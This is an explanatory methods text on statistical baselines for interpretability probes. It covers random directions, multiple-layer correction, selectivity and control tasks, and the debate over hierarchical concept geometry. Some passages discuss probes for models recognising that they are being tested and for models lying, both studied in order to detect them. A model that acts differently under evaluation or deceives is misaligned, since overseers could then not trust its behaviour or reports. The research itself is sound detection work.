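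Noël's ratio gives a rough estimate of the range of AUROCs to expect from random directions. The ratio, r = |δ|²/tr(Σ), is the squared distance between group means divided by the total variance within a group. If the separation d′ along a random direction is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation √r, the middle 95% of AUROCs runs from Φ(−1.96√(r/2)) to Φ(1.96√(r/2)). This range is 0.36 to 0.64 when r = 0.0625, and 0.08 to 0.92 when r = 1.

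Two studies of whether models can tell tests from ordinary use found that random directions performed near chance. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, the random draws varied little, which supports the paper's conclusion that its own directions, with AUROCs above 0.7 at the best layers, picked up something that arbitrary directions did not. However, the paper shows this variation only as a band of one standard deviation, which covers about two thirds of draws, and gives no figures for the band's width or for the draws' percentiles or maximum. Ten draws also can't produce a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09.

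The same study used a stricter baseline for another question, whether prompts that the probe scores as more test-like also lead the model to mention being tested. This baseline was the largest correlation among the ten random directions. The probe's best correlation beat it in only two of six models (0.188 against 0.134, and 0.159 against 0.124).

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reports the spread of scores for random directions. The paper's own direction separated 120 texts about testing and deployment with an AUROC of 0.81, while ten random directions at the same layer scored 0.48 ± 0.10. If 0.10 is the standard deviation, it is about twice what chance alone would give with 60 texts in each group, so the random directions probably picked up part of the difference between the groups. Even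 with that wider spread, 0.81 is about three standard deviations above 0.5.

That margin is less secure than it looks, because the standard deviation was estimated from only ten draws and its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.19. Out of 63 layers, Feng and colleagues also chose the one with the highest AUROC on the same 120 texts, but compared their result with random directions from that layer alone. A fair comparison would also pick the best layer for each random direction.

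### Correcting for many layers

Holm's method corrects a set of p-values for the number of tests. For 21 layers, it sorts the p-values, multiplies the smallest by 21, the next by 20 and so on, and stops at the first product above 0.05. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5% or less, no matter how the layers depend on each other.

The method needs at least 419 null draws to test 21 layers at the 0.05 threshold, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/420, and 21 times that is exactly 0.05. With 100 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099, and 21 times that is 0.21, so no layer can pass even if the real direction beats all 100 draws at every layer.

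The max-statistic needs fewer shuffles than Holm's method. For each shuffle, the researcher scores every layer with the same shuffled labels and keeps only the largest score. These maxima form the baseline for the largest real score. This gives one p-value for the whole set of layers, so 100 shuffles are enough to reach 0.0099. Using the same shuffle at every layer also preserves the dependence between layers, which Holm's method ignores.

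Scores from different layers should be put on a comparable scale before the maximum is taken, because some layers have much wider baselines than others. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the width of its shuffled-label baseline with the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance along one principal component. This ratio estimates how many dimensions the data effectively use. It equals the number of dimensions if all have the same variance and approaches 1 if one dominates. The rank correlation was between −0.78 and −0.98 across models, so layers that effectively used fewer dimensions tended to have wider baselines. A raw maximum would mostly reflect the layers with wide baselines. Dividing each score's distance from chance by the spread of its layer's baseline avoids this.

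Computing time is rarely a good reason for using few shuffles. *Excess Separability* (2026) trains its probes by ridge regression, whose predictions are a fixed linear function of the labels, so each new shuffle requires one matrix multiplication instead of retraining the probe. The paper estimates that 1,000 shuffles over 24 layers, with 1,000 texts in each set, would take seconds on a laptop. The same shortcut works for a difference in means, which is also linear in the labels.

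### A score of 0.98 that proves little

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Some fact-checking systems use a language model to split a text into single claims before checking each one. Yen gave such a model biographies with one altered year and told it to correct any mistakes it noticed. The model restored the true year in 108 claims and copied the altered one in 62.

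Yen wanted to know whether the model's representations revealed this conflict between the text and the model's knowledge. The probe was trained on a different dataset, NQ-Swap, which replaces the correct answer in a passage with a wrong one. If the probe had learned a general signal of conflict, it should have separated the 108 claims from the 62 without further training. Its AUROC was 0.98 at layer 28, the last layer, but varied widely at other layers. It was 0.53 at layer 22 and 0.28 at layer 13.

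At layer 28, the middle 95% of 1,000 isotropic random directions scored between 0.09 and 0.91. By the formula above, this range corresponds to a ratio of about 0.9, and about half of random directions should score above 0.68 or below 0.32. The claims are easy to separate in many ways, and probes that Yen trained directly on them scored 0.98 to 1.00 at every layer.

Yen computed p-values by drawing 2,000 directions of each of three kinds, using |AUROC − 0.5| as the score, and applying Holm's correction over layers 8 to 28. The counts in this table follow from the published p-values for layer 28.

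| Baseline | Null scores at least as far from 0.5 | p-value | After Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic directions | 1 of 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Directions with the covariance of the training data | 0 of 2,000 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| Directions with the covariance of the claims | 13 of 2,000 | 0.007 | 0.15 |

The probe passes the test against two kinds of random direction and fails it against the third. Before correction, all three p-values are below 0.01, so a researcher who had chosen layer 28 in advance could have reported a success on every baseline. But Yen had no reason to choose layer 28 in advance. Two rules from an earlier version of the study, meant to pick the best layer from the training data, both picked layer 20, where the probe scored 0.63.

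No other layer passed against any kind of random direction. A second comparison was between claims that contradicted the biography and claims that agreed with it. In that comparison, layer 18 had an uncorrected p-value of 0.046 against isotropic directions. This was the second smallest of the 21 p-values, so Holm's method multiplied it by 20, which gave a corrected p-value of 0.93.

Yen also retrained the probe on shuffled NQ-Swap labels, but only 100 times for the corrected test. With so few shuffles, nothing can pass after correction for 21 layers, so the result is uninformative.

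By contrast, the probe clearly passed the test of shuffling the claims' labels. The p-value for the maximum over all layers was 0.0005, the lowest that 2,000 shuffles allow. The probe's scores are therefore related to the labels, but so are those of most random directions. With two groups of 108 and 62 claims, chance alone would rarely move an AUROC outside 0.41 to 0.59. By the same rough estimate as before, about three quarters of random directions at layer 28 have AUROCs outside that range. Shuffling the labels therefore tests whether the ranking is related to them, but not whether that relation depends on how the direction was obtained.

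Before running the baselines, Yen required the probe to beat them in at least half of the layers, and it did not. Two things also complicate the result at layer 28: the model rescales its hidden states there, and Yen did not test whether the probe simply picks up the model's preparation for its next word. The score of 0.98 is therefore weak evidence that the probe found a general signal of conflict.

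### Directions from random personas

A random vector is a weak baseline for a direction built from carefully chosen material. A direction built from a few hundred texts about role-played characters already reflects how the model represents characters, whichever characters the researcher chose. The natural comparison is a direction built the same way from other characters.

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for a lie detector in *The Geometry of Lies*. They had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct play 12 deceptive and 13 honest characters, and subtracted the mean representation of the honest ones from that of the deceptive ones. They then projected each new reply onto this direction to get its lie score. Fifteen of the characters had been used for an earlier study's direction, and Al Zami and colleagues added the other ten, some of which falsely deny knowing something.

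The baseline used 35 roles drawn at random from the 274 characters that Lu and colleagues released with *The Assistant Axis*. Replies were collected with the same questions and filters, and the roles were then split at random into groups of the original sizes. Six tests and the use of 99 splits were fixed in advance, and 9,999 more splits were added later for corrected p-values. "Transfer" in this table is the average AUROC when a probe on one dataset's scores is applied to the others.

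| Score | Lie direction | Median of random splits | 97.5th percentile | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer between datasets | 0.916 | 0.524 | 0.828 | 0.002 |
| Average over five datasets | 0.899 | 0.609 | 0.814 | 0.002 |
| Transfer with a second direction added | 0.922 | 0.812 | 0.891 | 0.002 |
| New set of lies | 0.977 | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.002 |
| Lies about hazardous knowledge | 0.912 | 0.648 | 0.938 | 0.144 |
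| Gain from the ten added roles | 0.101 | −0.005 | 0.253 | 0.165 |

The lie direction passed four tests, but the baseline from random characters was high. On the new set of lies, half of the random splits scored above 0.80, which would look like a fairly good score for a lie detector without that comparison.

Wording may explain the failure on hazardous knowledge. In that dataset, 125 of the 139 lies deny knowledge, and most honest replies do not. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without looking inside the model, so any direction that tracks such wording will do well. When Al Zami and colleagues scored only the replies that consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." (78 lies and 112 honest replies), the lie direction's AUROC fell to 0.721, just inside the isotropic range, whose upper end was 0.733.

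In a more common analysis, adding the ten roles about denying knowledge to the lie detector raised its average over the five datasets by 0.101, and the average also rose in all three other models. For the last test in the table, Al Zami and colleagues added ten random roles to a random direction, and the average rose by at least as much about one time in six. The improvement on these datasets may be real, but it is not evidence that the choice of roles caused it.

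All the splits in this baseline reuse one draw of 35 roles, so even 10,000 splits don't measure how much the results would change with a different 35. The last test also adds roles only to random directions, and extra roles may not improve the earlier study's direction in the same way.

### When baselines disagree

The fair baseline depends on the claim. For the claim that a direction built from deceptive characters captures deception, the closest comparison is a direction built from other characters. For the weaker claim that a layer's representations separate two groups along some unusual direction, random isotropic directions may be enough. Each baseline can also mislead, for different reasons.

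One objection to isotropic directions is that they lie almost at right angles to the region that real hidden states occupy. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) raises this objection for experiments that change a model's state, where such a direction could disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the concept. It adds a control that draws random directions from a sparse autoencoder trained on real hidden states. The objection matters less for rankings, because the part of a direction at right angles to all differences between items adds the same amount to every projection, and the length of the remaining part does not affect the order. The greater problem for rankings is that isotropic directions may lean less towards the dominant dimensions than a trained direction does, which can make them too easy to beat.

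Covariance-matched directions can instead be too hard to beat. If Σ comes from the ranked items, it includes the difference between the two groups, so the "random" directions lean towards the difference under test. This may be why the covariance of the claims was the hardest baseline in Yen's study. Using the covariance of the training data avoids this problem, and the probe passed that test. Still, failing the harder test means that someone who knew only how the claims varied, and nothing about conflict, could have found an equally good direction by searching over random draws and layers.

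Comparing a result with covariance-matched random directions is uninformative when one dimension dominates the variance. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measured how much of a direction lies within a three-dimensional "moral" subspace, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a Qwen model, a single dimension held 59% of the variance. Nearly all covariance-matched directions pointed along it, and the 95th percentile of their scores was 0.92, so a real direction had almost no room to score higher. In OLMo-3, whose largest dimension held 1.4% of the variance, the 95th percentile was 0.26.

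A similar problem would affect an AUROC baseline. If one dimension dominates the projections onto almost all random directions, those directions produce nearly the same ranking or its reverse. The baseline is then far too strict if that dimension separates the groups, and far too lenient if it doesn't. Reblitz-Richardson recommends dividing each dimension by its standard deviation, then recomputing both the real direction and the baseline. In the Qwen model, this rescaling raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39.

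A direction rebuilt from shuffled labels can fail as a control because shuffling does not fully remove the concept. Suppose the differences within n pairs share a part δ, and each also has an individual part of typical length σ. Shuffling flips the signs of the differences at random, so averaging shrinks both parts by about the same factor, 1/√n. The shuffled direction is much shorter than the real one, but length has no effect on a ranking. Its cosine with δ is typically about |δ|/√(|δ|² + σ²), or 0.71 if the two parts are equally long. *SteerCheck* also warns that shuffled directions can be geometrically related to the real one.

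This probably explains why two tests disagree in *The Granularity Axis* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026). They ranked 75 social roles, from "Worried Parent" to "World Bank President", along a direction from small-scale to large-scale roles. In Qwen3-8B, the ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with five levels of scale that they had assigned beforehand. When they shuffled the levels and rebuilt the direction each time, the correlation was not significant. The evidence for the ranking was stronger when they shuffled the levels but kept the direction fixed.

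The fixed-direction test is too lenient here because 60 of the 75 ranked roles also helped to define the direction. But rebuilding the direction from random splits of the roles is a severe test. The first principal component held 53% of the variance among the roles, and the real direction had a cosine of 0.97 with it. Random splits will often give a direction close to that component too, and therefore a similar ranking or its reverse. The non-significant result suggests that many contrasts between these roles would recover the order, which is unsurprising because Qin and colleagues wrote the list to vary in scale. It does not mean that the order is wrong.

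Al Zami and colleagues had a related problem with a second direction, which they built from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer. The random splits they had planned to use as a baseline were uninformative, so they switched to balanced splits. None of 1,000 balanced splits matched the real direction on the identically worded replies. They chose this baseline after seeing the first one fail, so its result deserves less weight than one from a test fixed in advance, though the new baseline may well be better.

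Testing a direction that should pass, called a positive control, can show whether a baseline is too strict. Reblitz-Richardson left out one moral direction at a time, built the moral subspace from the others, and measured how much of the omitted one lay within it. At the token where OLMo-3 begins its reply, the scores were 0.40 to 0.47, while the 95th percentile for random directions was 0.557. Standardising the dimensions lowered this threshold only to 0.52, because the hidden states there had only about 15 effective dimensions. Since even the moral directions failed the test at that token, another direction's failure there would not show that it was unrelated to morality.

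## What does selectivity measure, and when does it fail?

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on a real task minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels. Researchers use it to judge whether a probe's score reflects the model's representations or the probe's ability to memorise. The size and even the sign of this difference depend on how the researcher assigns the random labels.

### Why a trained probe needs its own control

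A trained probe can memorise the labels of the items it is trained on, whereas the direction from "he" to "she" can't memorise the labels of the items it ranks, because it has no weights fitted to them. Testing a probe on new sentences shows whether it has memorised individual examples, but not whether it has memorised words, because most words in the new sentences also appeared in training. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to map the vector for "walk" to the label "verb". Such a probe will usually be right about "walk" in new sentences, even if it uses no information in the vector about the word's role there.

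Shuffling the labels separately for each occurrence of a word would not reveal whether the real probe had only memorised words. "Walk" would then have different labels in different sentences, so memorising words would not help the control probe. It would do badly even if the real probe relied entirely on memorisation.

### The control task

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, solved this problem by giving each word a fixed random label. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech, using sentences in which every word has one of 45 tags. The procedure has four steps:

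1. Draw one random tag for each distinct word, with the same frequencies as the real tags.
2. Give every occurrence of a word its random tag, in both the training and the test sentences. "Walk" might be an adverb everywhere.
3. Train a new probe of the same kind on the same vectors to predict the random tags.
4. Subtract its accuracy on held-out sentences from the real probe's accuracy.

The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so the control probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. It can do no better than chance on words that did not appear in training.

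Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with small neural networks that have one or two hidden layers. This table gives accuracies in percent for ELMo's first layer. Because of rounding, some selectivities differ by 0.1 from the gap between the accuracies shown.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
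| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 10 units each | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

All six probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but they differ greatly in how well they memorise. Reducing a single hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. Dropout, a popular safeguard that randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, did not help the multilayer probes on this task.

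Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and uses the word's identity to predict the tag.

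The control task measures how well a probe can memorise arbitrary tags, not how much it relied on memory for the real ones. A selectivity of 26 therefore does not mean that 26 of the 97 points came from grammatical information and the other 71 from memorised words. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that memorised words would also do well on the real task.

### The dispute over memorisation

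Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should not penalise powerful probes at all. They define the goal of probing as measuring the information that a representation R contains about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before seeing the representation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty after seeing it. No probe can leave less uncertainty on average than H(T | R), so subtracting what a probe leaves from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information the representation carries about the label. On this view, one should always use the best probe available, because it gives the tightest bound, and it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task.

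Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task. A lookup table can solve it without training by returning the tag each word had in the training data, and the most common tag for any new word. If 5% of test words are new and the most common tag is right for a fifth of them, the table scores 96%. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although learning a language involves a lot of memorising.

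Pimentel and colleagues accept that, on the information-theoretic view, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original text. If every word in every sentence gets a unique vector, one can in principle recover the sentence from the vectors. Measuring that information therefore reveals nothing about BERT. The researchers recommend that future work study how easy the information is to extract, but do not offer a way to measure this ease.

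Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. The fastText vectors left 0.39 bits and BERT's left 0.23, so the word alone removed 89% of the uncertainty. In six of eleven languages, BERT's vectors appeared to contain less information than fastText's. This is impossible in theory, because one can recover the word from BERT's vector. The researchers attribute this result to the difficulty of learning from limited data, so ease of extraction affected their results even with powerful probes.

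Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, do measure how easily tags can be extracted from representations, using description length. Suppose Alice has a list of vectors and their tags, and Bob has only the vectors. The description length is the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to reconstruct the tags. If a simple rule connects the vectors to the tags, she needs few bits.

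In their "online" version, Alice first sends 0.1% of the tags without any prediction, using log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 bits for each. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on those tags. Alice uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block, where a tag with predicted probability p takes −log₂ p bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the tags. The full message is short if the probe learns from few examples. A second version, the "variational" code, also counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, so a probe that needs many precise weights makes the message longer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses description-length probes.

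Voita and Titov applied both versions to the tasks of Hewitt and Liang, using the probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. This table shows the results for the variational code. Layer 0 holds ELMo's word vectors, which don't depend on context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Selectivity | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | −2.6 | 163 | 267 |
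| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 5.6 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 7.9 | 103 | 612 |

At layer 1, the accuracies differ by only 5.6 points, but the random tags take 5.5 times as many bits. At layer 0, selectivity is negative, but the real tags still take fewer bits to send. The online code gave similar results. Voita and Titov also found that description length changed little across ten probe sizes, whereas selectivity depends strongly on probe size.

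The three groups would interpret the same result differently. The probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on real tags and 92.8% on random ones. Hewitt and Liang would call the 97.3% weak evidence about ELMo and prefer the linear probe. Pimentel and colleagues would prefer the multilayer probe if it left less uncertainty about the tags, and would see the 92.8% as irrelevant to what ELMo encodes. Voita and Titov would compare the description lengths for the real and random tags. If the lengths differed as much as in their own experiment, they would conclude that the vectors have a much simpler relation to the real tags than to the random ones, even though the probe can memorise both.

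The advice to use the most powerful probe does not apply to projection rankings. A ranking requires the concept to lie along a single direction, so linearity is part of the claim being tested. The criticism of the control task still matters, because a linear probe can also memorise, as shown by its 71.2% score on random tags.

### The choice of control labels

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. This inference is safe only if the control labels let the control probe use the same shortcuts as the real one. Three studies from 2026 that used different control labels show how much the inference depends on the choice of labels.

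In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained multilayer probes to read the answers to 12 simple tasks, such as naming an object's usual colour, from the hidden states of six models. A probe was correct if the right word was among its top ten guesses, and the test objects did not appear in training. The colour probes scored between 0.82 and 0.88, which looks like clear evidence that the hidden states contain the colour.

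For the control task, Nadaf shuffled the answers among the objects. The control probes scored 0.88 to 0.99, matching or beating the real probe in every model. The scores were high because there are few common colours. A probe that ignores the object and always lists the ten most frequent colours scores about 0.88, and shuffling the answers preserves their frequencies, so the control probe could do the same. Memorising objects can't explain the scores, since the test objects were new. Nadaf required a selectivity of at least 0.05 and therefore rejected all six results as false positives. Scoring a fixed list of the ten most common colours would also have exposed the problem.

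By contrast, when the task was to give a word's first letter, the probe for one Gemma model scored 0.91 and its control 0.35. Results near the threshold are less secure because the test sets were small. Only 17 of the 85 objects were used for testing, so a single object changes the score by about 0.06, which is more than the required selectivity. For capital cities in one Mistral model, Nadaf counted a score of 0.118, or about two correct capitals out of 18, as a success because the control score was near zero.

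The second study, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026), trained linear probes at 19 points during the training of two Pythia models. Two of the tasks were to predict a word's dependency length (its distance from the word it grammatically depends on) and its dependency depth (the number of such links between it and the root of the sentence). The control labels produced negative selectivity for both tasks at all 19 points in both models.

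Wang and colleagues explain that the control labels depend only on the word, which is easy to read from the hidden state, while the true labels depend more on the rest of the sentence. The training and test sentences share words, so the control probe can memorise its labels. Negative selectivity therefore doesn't mean that the model lacks information about sentence structure. Selectivity rose steadily during training but stayed below zero. Hewitt and Liang had earlier found a selectivity of −0.7 for a multilayer probe on the related task of finding the word that each word depends on.

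*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a similar problem with a probe that uses prompts instead of a separate classifier. The probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random word tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. By selectivity, it was the worst of the probes compared, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone. A representation that makes words easy to recognise also makes their random labels easy to learn.

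The same study by Wang and colleagues also shows the reverse effect. Five of their tasks were to predict statistics such as how common a word or word sequence is. The training and test sets for these tasks contained different words or sequences, so the control probe could not have learned the random values in the test set. They scored these probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the mean, and negative for anything worse. The control scores were negative, so subtracting them made selectivity higher than the real probe's score. For some tasks, selectivity exceeded 1, the maximum for R².

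If Wang and colleagues had also used different words in the training and test sets for dependency length, the control probe could not have relied on memory, and selectivity would probably have been positive for the same model. Zero selectivity is therefore not a natural boundary between present and absent information, and selectivity values cannot be compared across tasks with different control labels.

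In the third study, the shortcut was position instead of word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* copied hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer directly, and used probes to predict which states would lead to the correct answer. States from early in the reasoning did so more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position.

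The study used two controls. The "origin" control gives all states at the same position one random label, so it tests whether the probe can learn an arbitrary pattern of positions. The "within-position" control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. This preserves the success rate at each position, so it tests how well the probe could do using position alone. The table shows averages over 25 tasks.

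| Model | Probe AUROC | Origin control | Within-position control | Selectivity, origin | Selectivity, within-position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 | 0.197 | 0.263 |

The within-position control is the better test of the suspected shortcut because it reproduces the real advantage of knowing the position. On average, the probes outperform both controls, but the results conflict on one task. On causal judgement questions, the Qwen probe had a selectivity of −0.021 against the origin control and 0.042 against the within-position control. The probe's AUROC was only 0.524, so the within-position control must have scored about 0.482, slightly below chance. The positive selectivity is therefore not evidence of a useful probe, which only the raw scores reveal.

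### Shortcuts and unused information

Selectivity can't show that a probe reads the concept it is named for. In Klein's correlated restaurant reviews, a probe that read only the verdict on the food would be right about the service 90% of the time. If each review were randomly assigned one of two equally common labels, a control probe would score about 50% on new reviews. Selectivity would then be 40 points, even though the "service" probe ignored the service. Random labels are unrelated to both food and service, so they can't reveal which one the probe was using.

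A more direct check is to measure how well the suspected shortcut predicts the real labels. Wang and colleagues did this for a probe that predicts whether the next verb will be singular or plural. Always choosing the more common answer was right 66.9% of the time, and using only the last word before the verb was right 84.7% of the time. The probe reached about 93%, so the last word alone does not explain its accuracy.

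Researchers can also make the shortcut useless in the test data. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, probed for properties such as whether a character in a story acted intentionally. For their constructed stories, they trained each probe on seven types of scenario and tested it on an eighth, so recognising a familiar scenario would not help. Both checks are stricter than random labels, but each covers only the shortcut the researchers suspected.

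High selectivity, like any other probe score, can't show that the model uses the information, because probing doesn't test how changing the hidden states affects the output.

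## Do nonsense concepts and untrained networks give the same results?

Researchers can check a method by running it unchanged on material that lacks the structure they claim to have found. They can replace the concept with a list of unrelated words, or the trained model with one with random weights. If the result stays the same, it is not evidence for the claim. Results from untrained networks need more careful interpretation than results from nonsense words, because untrained networks still carry information about their input text.

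### Hierarchies as right angles

One dispute over nonsense concepts is about projection plots and angles rather than rankings. It is still relevant to rankings because each plot shows projections onto two or three directions, and the researchers built each direction from a list of words.

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) studied the vectors that a model uses to choose its next token. Each token in the vocabulary has one, called its "unembedding" vector. The larger this vector's dot product with the model's final hidden state, the more likely the token is to come next. Gemma-2B, the main model in the study, has about 256,000 of these vectors, each with 2,048 numbers.

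The main claim is that a category's vector is perpendicular to the difference between a subcategory's vector and the category's. Suppose the vectors for animal, mammal and bird were (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1). Mammal minus animal is (0, 1), and its dot product with (2, 0) is zero. Adding the animal vector to the hidden state would then raise the scores of mammals and birds equally, making animals more likely without changing the balance between the two. Park and colleagues prove that the vectors must be perpendicular in this way if every concept has a vector that changes only that concept.

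They also claim that the vectors for alternatives such as mammal, bird and fish form a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. If the three vectors lay on one line, any movement along it that made fish more likely would also change the relative odds of mammal and bird.

Both claims depend on how one measures angles. Park and colleagues first "whiten" the unembedding vectors:

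g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]).

Here γ(y) is the vector for token y, E[γ] is the average vector and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix over the vocabulary. The formula subtracts the average and rescales the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in all directions. If token vectors had a standard deviation of 3 in one dimension and 1 in another, with no correlation, whitening would divide the first coordinate by 3. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) would become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the angle between them would grow from 37 to 90 degrees. A matching change to the hidden states keeps the model's output the same. Whitening is meant to put concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a text and the sex of its subject, at right angles.

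To test the claims, they took 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. For each category, they looked for a direction along which its words had high and nearly equal projections. The angles were close to 90 degrees, as the theory predicted.

### The same pictures from random words

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the published code on concepts they thought should not show the pattern. They used words for six kinds of emotion, and five lists of about 100 unrelated words each. On axes built from sadness and from emotions in general, words for joy looked as perpendicular to sadness as the animal categories had in the original plots. The lists of unrelated words also produced right angles and simplices, as did the animal words when the researchers replaced Gemma's unembedding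 vectors with random numbers.

The emotion test is the weakest of the three. A vector for sadness, as Park's team defines it, separates sad words from all other words. Words for joy should therefore score near zero on it, and so should the word "table". A scale from sadness to joy would need the difference between two category vectors. The critics object that opposites ought to point in opposite directions. This is a reason not to use a single category vector as a scale between opposites, but it does not contradict the theory.

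The random lists are much more damaging, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* explains them with an imaginary model that has six tokens, a to f, and six dimensions. If we ignore the subtraction of the average, whitening makes all six token vectors perpendicular to each other. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a alone a "lant". Give each token vector length 1, and let a category's vector be the average of its tokens' vectors. The blegg vector then has a dot product of 1/3 with the lant vector and 1/3 with itself, so its dot product with the difference between them is zero. This invented hierarchy satisfies the main claim exactly. (The critics add the token vectors instead of averaging them, which gives 1 − 3 = −2. Their conclusion still holds, because the original definition of a category vector's length gives the average here.)

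Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all its token vectors perpendicular. But two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of only 0.02, so invented hierarchies should nearly satisfy the claim.

The plots show neat clusters for a related reason. With only a few hundred words in 2,048 dimensions, there is a direction that gives the words any chosen projections, so a method that searches for a direction with nearly equal projections can succeed with any list. The scaling also guarantees that the words used to build a vector have an average projection onto it of exactly 1, in units of its squared length. Park and colleagues plotted the same words they had used to build the vectors, so the plots were almost certain to show neat clusters.

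### The reply

The later version of the paper added baselines to test whether the right angles come from high dimensionality or from overlap between the word lists. In one, Park and colleagues replaced each category's parent with a randomly chosen category. In another, they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, so that "dog" might receive the vector for "diamond". They also repeated the analysis with a random 70% of the words, sampled separately for each category. The table shows the cosine between the parent's vector and the difference vector (child minus parent).

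| Vectors | Parent | Words used | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | All | Near 0 |
| Real | Random | All | Far from 0 |
| Shuffled | Real | All | Near 0 |
| Real | Real | Separate 70% samples | Near 0 |
| Shuffled | Real | Separate 70% samples | About −0.2 |

The random-parent baseline shows that the near-orthogonality of unrelated vectors is not enough to explain the result, but this baseline is weak. If child c and parent p are perpendicular and equally long, subtracting p from c gives a vector that points partly away from p, and its cosine with p is −1/√2, or about −0.71. So a random parent would fail the test even if the real hierarchy had no special geometry.

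Shuffling is the more revealing baseline because it removes the meaning and the right angles remain. Park and colleagues explain this with the calculation that also applies to the bleggs. Suppose a child category contains "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its parent contains these three plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". If the word vectors are perpendicular and have squared length d, the parent's average has a dot product of d/6 with the child's average and d/6 with itself. These are equal because the child's words are a subset of the parent's, so the parent's average is perpendicular to the difference between the two averages. The critics were therefore right that the right angles on the full word lists are not evidence of semantic structure.

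Separate samples break this overlap, because some of the child's sampled words are missing from the parent's sample. For meaningless vectors, the same calculation predicts a cosine of about −0.3/√(k − 0.4) when the parent has k times as many words as the child. This is −0.24 for k = 2 and −0.19 for k = 3, so the observed −0.2 is about what vectors with no semantic structure would give.

The cosines for the real vectors stayed near zero under the same split, which overlap cannot explain. Words in a real category resemble each other, so a vector built from a sample of them also fits the category's other words. For category vectors that are simple averages, a cosine of zero means that the child's words have the same average projection onto the parent's vector as the parent's own words. Mammals, for example, score the same on "animal" on average as animals in general, even when many of the mammals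 were not used to build the animal vector.

### What survives of the hierarchy claim

The best evidence comes from held-out words. The researchers built each noun category's vector from 70% of its words and projected the remaining 30% onto it. The held-out words scored near 1 and random words near 0, as the theory predicts. With shuffled vectors, the held-out words also scored near 0. A nonsense list can produce a tidy plot of its own words, but we can't use it to predict which other words belong on the list.

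The vectors for sibling categories, such as mammal and bird, have a substantial cosine similarity in the real model but are nearly perpendicular after shuffling. Neither category is a subset of the other, so this similarity cannot come from the kind of overlap that produces right angles between parent and child.

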